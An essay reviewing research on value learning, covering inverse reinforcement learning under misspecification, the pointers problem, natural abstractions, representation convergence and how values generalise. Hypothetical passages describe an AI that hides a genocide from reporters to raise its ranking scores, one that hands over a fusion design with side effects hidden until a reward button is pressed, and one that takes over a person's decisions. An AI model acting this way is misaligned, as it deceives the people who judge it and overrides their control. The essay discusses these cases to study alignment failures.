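None of the three models is reliable if it assumes the wrong discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards than earlier ones) or the wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give nearly correct values, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed otherwise. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every course of action identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the mistake about either the discount rate or how actions lead to outcomes, no standard model can guarantee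 a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. Skalse and Abate consider a distance of 0.5 very large.

For example, if Ana values £1 next year as much as 90p today, she is indifferent between £900 now and £1,000 next year, and between £900,000 now and £1 million next year. A learner that assumes her rate is 91p calculates that waiting is worth an extra £10 today in the first case and £10,000 in the second. To explain her indifference, the learner has to conclude that she dislikes something about the later million, and that avoiding it is worth £10,000 to her. The mistake about her discount rate is a penny in the pound in both cases, but the invented dislike grows with the sums involved.

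Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies smoothly with reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can lead the learner to infer a completely different reward function. That error may do little harm, because the scale compares rankings and ignores how strongly people hold them. Someone who slightly prefers cake to fruit might choose cake 51 times in 100, and someone who slightly prefers fruit might choose cake 49 times. A learner that confuses the two gets the ranking exactly backwards, so the distance is 1, but neither person loses much because their preferences are weak.

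### Ordinary errors and worst cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, because they also look at what happens on average. They first show that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, one can always invent a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose data mislead the learner badly. This invented human is biased towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like that.

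They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if a person goes off vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises, raising it further never brings her back to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one, $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds, and $D$ is the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's actual behaviour. Halving $D$ halves the upper bound on the expected error.

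Experiments support the theory. In three small grid worlds, a simulated player walked past lava towards a goal whose reward the learner had to infer, with a lesser reward available on the way. Thirty per cent of moves went astray. Some players underestimated that risk and others were too impatient. Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. Finally, ten real people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and mixed it in growing proportions into a model of a near-perfect pilot. In every experiment, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the human improved, and it never suddenly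 became badly wrong.

This is reasonable evidence that everyday errors are milder than the worst case, although the tests were easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model of the ten pilots by mixing in the pilots' recorded behaviour on landings where the goal was already known.

The theoretical guarantee can also be very loose. With five possible moves, rewards no larger than 1, and Ana's discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit that Hong and colleagues derive for impatient players shows only that $D$ is below about 11. On the same scale, someone who always makes the same move differs from a model that predicts random moves by just 1.6.

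Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues' distance measure can treat two reward functions as close when they rank everything in opposite orders. They add that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation task that violates it. Still, the two sets of theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee nearly correct values, and Hong and colleagues show that it often produces them anyway, at least in simple tasks.

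*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner with a false model still arrives at a definite reward function, which may not be the person's own. The learner therefore gets no warning that its model is wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, explains one way this happens. If a model leaves out something that affects people's choices, the inferred reward can partly reflect their beliefs. A learner could likewise decide that Ben likes anchovies when he only thought the can held tuna. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole picture of how the world works, which behaviour also doesn't fully determine.

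*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an encouraging theorem about a person who is slightly mistaken about her objective, or more erratic than the learner assumes. If one nearby reward function explains what she does in every environment, the reward the learner infers works in new environments about as well as she does. That may be enough for narrow value learning, but not for ambitious value learning.

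### Learning the errors from data

A learner could try to discover a person's bias instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to stand in for the planner. They added assumptions because of the theorem on planners and rewards. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the cake-hater, who consistently does what he himself considers worst. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.

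The people were simulated walkers on a small grid. One gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. Another foresaw the temptation and took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. Others misjudged the risk of slipping, or looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner from data could be more accurate than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with knowledge of particular human biases.

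Shah and colleagues, whose experiment dates from 2019, expected their method to improve as neural planners did. The experiment also bears on the wider argument about what is holding value learning back, because once they had supplied a couple of simple assumptions, the main obstacle in their test was the learning algorithm.

### What people know about one another's errors

The assumptions in that experiment were modest, and perhaps value learning needs nothing stronger. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them, and hope that a very small set would let a learner infer the rest from data. Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out absurd explanations, such as the cake-hater, but it doesn't help much in choosing between plausible ones. The student might plan badly or might enjoy working late, and either kind of person can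 be fairly good at getting what they want.

People usually settle such cases without difficulty. Two friends who watched the student miss her deadline would agree that she had misjudged the time. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people often agree in these judgements, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong later suggested that people have a model of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting others. On this account, people reach similar judgements because their models are similar. To exploit this, he proposed that developers could train an AI to recognise lies about facts, then give it a large collection of statements about values. If people lie about both in much the same way, the AI could tell which professed values are sincere.

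This would be useful extra evidence, but sincerity is a weak test. Many people sincerely say they love animals but never notice how little this affects what they do. A sincere statement can also be too vague to act on. "I value animals", for example, doesn't specify what the speaker would give up for them. People also do not always agree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared judgement is therefore most reliable in ordinary cases like the student's.

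Psychologists can describe some mistakes more exactly. People typically choose \$110 in 31 days over \$100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them would rather have the \$100 immediately. Researchers describe this with a formula called hyperbolic discounting, which they have built into learning algorithms. A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone standing near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows her preference.

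But measuring a bias requires knowing the person's goal. In a laboratory the psychologist often sets the goal, for example by paying for correct answers. Shah and colleagues told their learner what the person wanted in some tasks, and Hong and colleagues knew the goal when they watched the ten pilots. A designer can apply a bias measured this way to the student's deadlines only by assuming that it works similarly there. That assumption is risky, since anchoring seems to differ even between chocolate and wine. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing more kinds of task, but more testing doesn't help with the problem of the cake-hater.

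Mindermann and Armstrong show that learning what a person wants would create another problem. An AI that knows what he wants, and knows that he pursues it imperfectly, can score higher by taking over his decisions than by leaving them to him. The planner and reward account gives no weight to his running his own life. If he cares about that, the reward has to include it, and the learner has to discover that it does.

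### A habit that may be a bias or a value

In a possibly apocryphal story, a psychology professor who taught a class on conditioning paced as he lectured. His students agreed to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why, because he hadn't noticed. Suppose his next class pays attention wherever he stands, and he still stands in the corner.

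An AI that arranges his lecture room could interpret his habit in two ways. He may want an attentive audience, in which case the habit is left over from a time when using the corner helped him get one. Or he may have grown fond of the corner itself. Conditioning explains how the habit began, but not which interpretation is true now, because similar processes also give people tastes that nobody calls mistakes. His colleagues might well disagree about which is true. The AI could ask him, but he has never thought about it, and his answer may depend on whether the question mentions the trick.

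Watching him for longer might help. If he drifts back towards the middle after a few weeks, the corner was probably a means to an end. If he doesn't, he may like it there, or the habit may be slow to fade, and the AI couldn't tell which without assuming something about how fast habits fade. In a lecture room, a wrong guess means he walks a few extra steps. But a man may have worked sixty hours a week ever since his first employer trained him to, and an AI managing his career would have to decide whether to protect those hours or help him cut them.

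## Values that refer to things in a person's picture of the world

The man who works sixty hours a week may say that he does it for his children's happiness. Even if an AI could separate his wants from his habits and found that he meant it, it would still have to work out what "happiness" refers to, and its model of the world may describe children in terms he would not recognise. Value learning therefore also depends on whether the concepts in which people value things correspond to something that an AI can find in its own, different model.

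John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who studies the mathematics of abstraction, calls the search for that correspondence the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he describes it as the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He assumes a person who reasons perfectly, so none of the difficulty comes from human error.

### Caring about things one cannot observe

This person has a model of the world, made up of variables that influence one another, and she always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. Most of the variables are latent, meaning she infers them and never observes them directly. For example, she infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes. Her utility, like almost everyone's, depends on these inferred things rather than on the light itself.

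A person cares about how the things in her picture of the world really are, whatever she believes about them. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, she wants him to be living happily somewhere, even if she never finds out whether he is. A convincing forged letter from him would not give her what she wants. Wentworth also imagines people who pay to have their names engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If the engraver left their names off, they would not get what they wanted, even though they would never know.

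Her values also cover people she has never thought about. Wentworth compares her model of the world to a computer program that defines an infinite list but calculates only the entries that are needed. To choose between two actions, she only has to work out what differs between them, so she can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it. But if none of her choices affects the stranger, an observer could record everything she ever does and still not learn that she cares about him.

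### Two worlds in photographs

An AI might try to learn a person's values by showing her snapshots of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In Wentworth's example, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country in one of two worlds. She would much prefer the world without the genocide, but the AI doesn't yet know that this difference matters, so it doesn't draw her attention to it. She usually sees nothing wrong in the snapshots and ranks the two worlds about equally, but occasionally a snapshot includes a news broadcast showing mass graves, and she ranks that world low.

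If $X$ stands for the state of everything she cares about, her utility is $u(X)$, but her rankings follow

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid \text{pictures}\,],$$

which is her estimate of that utility from what she has seen. A learner trained to predict the rankings will learn the estimate. Suppose she gives 10 points to a world whose pictures look fine and 0 to one whose pictures show mass graves. When the press covers a genocide widely, half of the sets of pictures show graves, so such worlds average 5 points. When the killers keep reporters out, only one set in fifty does, and the average is 9.8. Worlds without a genocide get 10. An AI that maximises this score gains 4.8 points by keeping reporters out, and stopping the killing would earn it only 0.2 more. If hiding the genocide is easier, the AI will hide it.

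A person could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. Wentworth answers that this works only if she can predict everything the actions would cause, her model of the world is accurate, and that model can represent the actions. A medieval farmer, for example, could not usefully rank two plans for genetic engineering.

### Concepts without a counterpart

To the person herself, her concept of a tree feels like a direct reference to something outdoors. A designer has to make that reference explicit, by saying which part of the AI's model, or of the world, the concept stands for. This can fail in three ways:

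- The AI's model may contain no matching variable. A program could predict a forest by simulating every molecule in it, with no single quantity that stands for a tree.
- The person may never have estimated the variable, as with the stranger in Mumbai. The AI then has no judgement of hers against which to check its interpretation.
- The person's model may be wrong, so that what she values does not exist.

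In the last case, a person cares about something that is missing from the AI's model of the world. For example, a widow might leave the radio on because she believes her husband's ghost gets lonely. An AI that adopted her model would put effort into entertaining the ghost, and would make poor predictions about everything else her belief affects. If the AI kept its own model, that model would not include a ghost, so the AI could not relieve its loneliness. It could assure her that the ghost is happy, but then it would be satisfying her estimate of how the ghost feels, as it did with the photographs.

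Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, suggested in the comments on *The Pointers Problem* that an AI should learn which ways of revising their concepts people endorse when something they cared about turns out not to be real. People have plenty of experience with such revisions, so in his view designers should not impose a solution. The widow might decide that she had wanted to honour her husband's memory, or that she was the lonely one. Wentworth accepted that ghosts need something like this, but for most concepts he expects there to be a general translation method that reports an error, instead of returning a wrong answer, when it finds no counterpart.

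Demski's proposal treats the widow more sensibly than either model alone would, but it also requires the AI to infer which revision of her belief she would endorse. The AI would have very little evidence for this, since she has probably never revised a belief like this one before. How the AI breaks the news could also influence which revision she endorses.

### Concepts that different minds share

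All of this would be much easier if people and AIs tended to form the same concepts anyway. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides it into three claims: many kinds of mind in this world arrive at roughly the same concepts, those concepts are mostly the ones humans use, and they come from the small amount of information about any part of the world that still matters far away from it.

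The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to somebody across the field, because noise in the air between them wipes out their effects. Information about the tree as a whole survives, and some of it also applies to other trees, so a mind with limited memory does well to keep that summary and discard the rest. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Wentworth's telephone theorem, which he proved for worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, is that the only information that remains relevant over long distances is information that passes along almost perfectly at every step. The theorem is about the world, and he acknowledges that it doesn't yet establish which minds will use these summaries.

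He also points out that a baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. Picking out the right concept from every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images would take something like $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples if the baby had nothing else to go on. So babies must begin with a strong sense of what sort of thing a word might refer to. This is persuasive about babies, but they have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them the word, and a machine might not make the same guess. Researchers can test whether it does.

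### Whether models' concepts converge

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and it treats inputs with similar lists as similar. Researchers can therefore compare two networks by checking whether both group the same inputs together, without knowing what the numbers mean. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

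*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested this on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their captions. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when nothing connects them. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from shuffled captions. One of their measures takes the ten images closest to a given image and counts how many of their captions are also among the ten closest to its caption. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. After the correction, the overlap still rose with the language model's capability (a correlation of about 0.85). For a measure that compares the whole arrangement of images with that of captions, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. They conclude that networks' representations are increasingly similar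 in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart they are.

Later work disputes how to interpret such scores. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap collapses with many more images, and inferred that the shared structure is coarse. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly due to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger collection, which makes the test finer. They also argue that the drop from 0.86 to 0.45 could be a side effect of picking the best-matching layers of each network before correcting the score. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

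What the networks converge on matters more for value learning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus about what the networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations, and that similarity scores do not establish what a representation is about. Networks could also agree because they learn from similar data, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that an AI of a different kind would share their concepts.

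Studies comparing language models' concepts with people's give mixed results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only to predict text develop human-like relationships between concepts, which stay consistent across contexts. Studdiford (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave more than 75 models a standard test in which they judged the similarity of three concepts at a time. Training a model to follow instructions was among the best predictors of human-like judgements, while the model's size made little difference. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models were closer to people, but size accounted for only about 16% of the variation.

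People and models can also give similar answers while using different concepts. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked people and four models to rate 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm and humour. The ratings agreed closely, but the patterns of similarity underlying them differed, most of all for idioms and Gen Z slang, and larger versions of one model did no better. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for solving puzzles on coloured grids. People usually described the concept the puzzle's designer intended, such as an object, whereas the models more often referred to individual cells, rows and columns.

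The least favourable result comes from *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compared the properties that people and models associate with abstract concepts. It found that models rely more on related words, and less on emotions and inner states, than people do. The best model's associations correlated with people's at only about 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97. Models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. If this holds generally, Wentworth's claim that different minds converge could be true of these models while his claim that they converge on human concepts is false.

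So the evidence supports the hypothesis better for dogs and apples than for fairness or dignity, and people's most important values tend to involve abstract concepts. But a learner may not need to share a concept to use it. A model that describes grief mainly through related words might still predict very accurately which situations people would call grief. People can also learn some concepts from machines. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that humans and machines form different concepts, describes how researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

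### Why pointing may be harder than learning

Even if an AI had all the right concepts, its designers would still have to direct it to them, and Wentworth considers this the harder part. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation predicts everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but a designer has no way to say where. Learning values in this sense only takes a model good enough to contain them, but pointing to them requires locating them well enough to use them as a target.

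Trained networks are easier to search than such a simulation, because many of them represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple combination of a few. Wentworth estimated a 70% or so chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would also have a simple representation of human values. He later became more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, putting the chance at 85% or more, but he was less sure about the values themselves.

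If a network did represent human values simply, ordinary training might find them by luck. When developers go on to train it with human feedback, it could use the values it already represents to predict the feedback quite well, and might never learn anything more specific. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to lead the network to those values, but too noisy to reveal how the raters form their judgements. In the genocide example, a handful of rankings might suggest that the woman dislikes mass killing, while thousands would also teach the AI about press coverage. This is why Wentworth thinks better data could make things worse. He also thinks the right level of noise may not exist. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of success if values have a simple representation, and about 10% overall, but these are personal estimates, not based on experiments.

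Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on *The Pointers Problem* that Wentworth had combined two separate problems. Ngo expected an advanced AI to understand very well what people mean by their words, and this understanding would settle which of its variables correspond to theirs. He called getting the AI to care about those variables the motivation problem. A person could talk to an alien about human happiness until they agreed exactly on what it was, and the alien might still not care about it.

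Wentworth replied that designers need to know where the concept is to build a training signal that refers to it. Suppose they train an AI to maximise how often they press a button, and promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may understand precisely what they want and still hand over a design with side effects that they won't notice until they have pressed the button. Another commenter added that "understanding" could mean that the AI's concept refers to the same things in the world as the person's concept, or only that the AI is good at predicting how the person reacts to the word.

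Ngo's distinction is sound, and it roughly matches the one between inner alignment (the indifferent alien) and outer alignment (the badly chosen button). He is also right that a sentence in English would be a sufficient pointer for an AI that already carried out every instruction as its author meant it. But somebody has to train the AI to do that, and the people who judge whether it has obeyed are in the same position as the woman with the photographs.

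### Values that people do not fully know

Another commenter asked why a training signal must point exactly at the right values, when the brain's reward system apparently doesn't and people acquire values anyway. Wentworth and David Lorell later proposed an account of how people's rewards and values are related, in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They start from the observation that people often want something, get it and are disappointed. People describe this as having been wrong about what they wanted, so they seem to hold beliefs about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about those values.

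In their example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste, and concludes that they are good. When somebody tells him that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When somebody else says that they are very healthy, he raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. Finally he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, so his disgust is weak evidence about them. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass suggests rain, but much less strongly once you notice that the sprinkler is on.

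If this is right, a person's values are latent variables even to that person. An AI should then treat what he says and chooses as the product of his current, possibly mistaken, estimate of his values. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would not fit this case, because it requires a human who fully knows his own values.

One critic answered that a person who tries escamoles learns about escamoles and nothing about his values. The critic also argued that if he is now embarrassed by an ideal he held as a teenager, his values have changed, and there is no reason to suppose a deeper value stayed the same. The critic compared this to wine, which changes as it matures and does not become something it always was.

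In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell try to distinguish learning about one's values from having them change. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still discover a scratch on it, and it makes sense to speak of one object as long as that is the most compact way to describe the images. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of them compactly describes the rewards the brain produces. Pregnancy and ageing alter those rewards for years, so it is simpler to say that the person's values have changed. By contrast, a man who believes he wants power may find that he is too squeamish to trample on anyone for it. If he realises that he would have felt the same at any earlier time, he has learned something about values he already had.

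This answers the critic in clear cases but leaves others open. Rats avoid very salty food until they are short of salt, and then they enjoy it. A commenter thought the rats had valued a balanced body all along. Wentworth agreed, provided that one constant value describes their rewards more compactly than two successive ones. Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug's rush to a fault in the television, which viewers would not mistake for part of the object on screen, but another commenter pointed out that some users say they love the drug. Upbringing raises a similar difficulty. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to feel rewarded for doing his duty, but as with the lecturer's corner, we cannot tell from his feelings whether he has acquired a value or only a habit.

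Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their account could be empirically false. A person's rewards might have no compact description in terms of consistent values. If so, the person's beliefs about their values would not refer to anything, and an AI looking for those values would find nothing.

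## Values that explain one another and may have a compact source

If a person's values had no compact description, an AI could only learn them one at a time, and people reveal very few of them. De Font-Reaulx has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, so an AI that had watched him all his life would have seen no sign that he wants his bedroom free of scorpions. He uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting such values from the ones a person has revealed.

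The problem grows as the AI becomes more powerful. A program that chooses the next song only has to predict musical taste, and Spotify does this successfully by comparing listeners. An AI that could release a new technology would have to predict how people feel about outcomes no one has experienced. De Font-Reaulx argues that purely statistical methods can't do this, because there are no precedents to generalise from. He also expects them to work badly for values that depend on the details of one person's life.

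### Working out one value from another

De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health and a scorpion would threaten it. An AI could reason in the same way. In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam gets a flu shot. An observer can infer from this that she values being vaccinated, and from that value that she wants to avoid the flu. Conversely, someone who knows that she wants to avoid the flu, and that she believes the vaccine helps, can predict that she will get the shot.

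He expresses this as a formula for $V(o)$, the value that a person places on an outcome $o$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first term, $r(o)$, is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake. The outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the things that $o$ affects, and Impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of each one, according to the person's own beliefs:

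$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

Suppose that Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that her risk of catching it is 10% if she gets the vaccine and 30% if she doesn't. Being vaccinated is worth nothing to her in itself, so its whole value comes from its effect on the flu:

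$$(-100 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9) - (-100 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.7) = -10 + 30 = 20$$

If she were already immune, her risk would be zero either way, and being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her. If she hated needles, $r$ might be −5, which would lower the total from 20 to 15.

The probabilities must describe what the vaccine causes. Suppose Miriam thinks most people who get vaccinated are nurses, and that nurses catch more flu than anyone else. Hearing that a stranger is vaccinated would then raise her estimate of the stranger's risk, even though she believes the vaccine lowers it. De Font-Reaulx avoids this problem by having the person imagine that the outcome happens, without revising her beliefs about what led to it. The sum must also include only direct effects. If the flu costs Miriam a week's pay, her −100 already includes the lost pay, and listing it separately would count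 it twice.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss most of this. It would naturally infer from Miriam's trip to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. An AI that believed this would send her for the shot even if she were already immune, and would have no reason to warn her that a colleague was ill.

Sotala describes a case from American law in which the reasons behind a preference mattered. Traditionally, a landowner also controlled everything above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Under that rule, every flight across the country would have involved countless trespasses. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A learner that had recorded landowners' preference for unlimited ownership, but not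 the reasons for it, could not have worked this out.

### Basic values and false beliefs

De Font-Reaulx says that evidence from neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this structure, because it shows the brain calculating expected values. But people could make such calculations when they choose without all their values fitting into one consistent hierarchy. The scorpion example also depends more on statistics than he implies. He can infer the cousin's attitude to scorpions because he knows from other people that nearly everyone values their health, and instrumental reasoning extends that knowledge to a new case rather than replacing it.

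The formula also takes $r$ as given. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give any reason for hating pain. Every chain of reasons has to stop at a basic value like this, and how much the formula helps depends on how many basic values there are. De Font-Reaulx considers it empirically implausible that people value only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake, which would leave a learner little to discover. He lists fast cars, free speech, a proof of Fermat's last theorem and the survival of the tiger among the things people value. He holds that there is an order beneath the apparent mess, but he doesn't derive these examples from anything more basic. The tiger's survival is hard to explain as a means to something else when the person who values it will never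 see a tiger.

People's own explanations are an unreliable guide to which of their values derive from which. Sotala describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately said this was wrong. When asked why, they gave reasons like birth defects, and they did not change their minds when reminded that the story had ruled these out. A learner that relied on their explanation would treat the objection as derived from a concern about birth defects, and would wrongly predict that contraception would remove it. Haidt thinks moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement and serves to justify it. If he is right, some values that look derived are basic, or have a source that the person can't report.

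Even where values are derived, the learner needs to know what the person believes. Miriam might rate the vaccine at 20 because she rates the flu at −100 and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by 20 percentage points, or because she rates the flu at −200 and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by 10 points. The difference matters when the AI has to decide how much trouble she should take over a mask that cuts the risk by five points, because the mask would be worth 5 to her in the first case and 10 in the second.

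Her beliefs may also be false. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who thinks smoking barely affects his health and would not smoke if he thought otherwise. Suppose he values the enjoyment at 10 and serious illness at −100, and believes smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point. By the formula, smoking is worth 9 to him. If it really raises the risk by 20 points, smoking would be worth −10 to him with accurate beliefs. An AI could calculate both values and still not know whether to buy him cigarettes. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question to future work by engineers and philosophers.

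His approach works best for large disasters. A person who has never considered some unprecedented catastrophe would still object to it, because it would destroy nearly everything she values. The learner can infer this without knowing exactly which of those things are basic. The approach is much less helpful when an outcome serves one basic value but harms another, because whether she would object then depends on the size of each $r$.

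### How many demonstrations it takes

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that people's values can be learned only because they have few basic components. Evolution has to adjust behaviour through small genetic changes, and the post argues that motivation therefore had to pass through a few simple channels. Suppose the world can please or displease a person in $n$ separate ways, but her brain compresses these into $k$ signals before they affect what she does. If $k$ is small, a learner has only a few numbers to estimate.

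To show how much this matters, the post uses a result from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a learner that watches an expert perform a task. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as whether a car has just hit another one or is in the right-hand lane, and the learner doesn't know the weights. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner can do almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

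$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the learner's total score may fall short of the expert's, and $\delta$ is the chance that the method fails. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the reward counts, which is roughly 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. With that value and the post's choices of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

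This does not follow. The post describes the result as the number of demonstrations needed, but Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many are enough. Far fewer might also be enough, so their theorem can't show that anything is impossible, however large the numbers are.

The numbers are also larger than they need to be, because the post treats an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. Abbeel and Ng cap the reward at 1 per step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible total is 100, and a shortfall of 0.1 is 0.1% of that. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum would be an $\epsilon$ of 10, which would reduce the number of demonstrations by a factor of 10,000.

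A later theorem weakens the argument further. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, developed another algorithm for the same problem and proved that it needs no more than

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is a third of $\epsilon$ if there are no other sources of error. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm, which grows very slowly. Syed and Schapire believe that this part of their analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as well.

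| Demonstrations that suffice at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 formula, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 120 million | 21 billion |
| 2004 formula, $\epsilon = 10$ | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Later formula, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 110 million | 190 million |

With the 2004 formula, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number by about 180. With the later one it doesn't even double.

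Experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than either formula suggests. Either Abbeel or Ng drove a simulated car along a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features and learned each style from that single drive well enough for an observer to recognise it. At the post's settings, the 2004 formula gives nearly 200 million demonstrations for 15 features. In another experiment, the learner navigated a grid with 64 regions, a few of which contained rewards. It approached the expert's score after a few demonstrations, and needed fewer still when the researchers told it in advance which regions mattered. So the post is right that fewer dimensions make learning easier, but it greatly overstates how much harder learning becomes with many.

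Being able to learn from very few demonstrations would not solve the value generalization problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds behaviour that scores about as well as the expert's, but not necessarily the expert's true reward. That is enough for narrow value learning. They also had to give the algorithm the features. A person whose values had ten components would be easy to learn from if somebody knew what those components were. The post acknowledges that mapping the structure of the bottleneck could still go fatally wrong.

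### One direction for elephants

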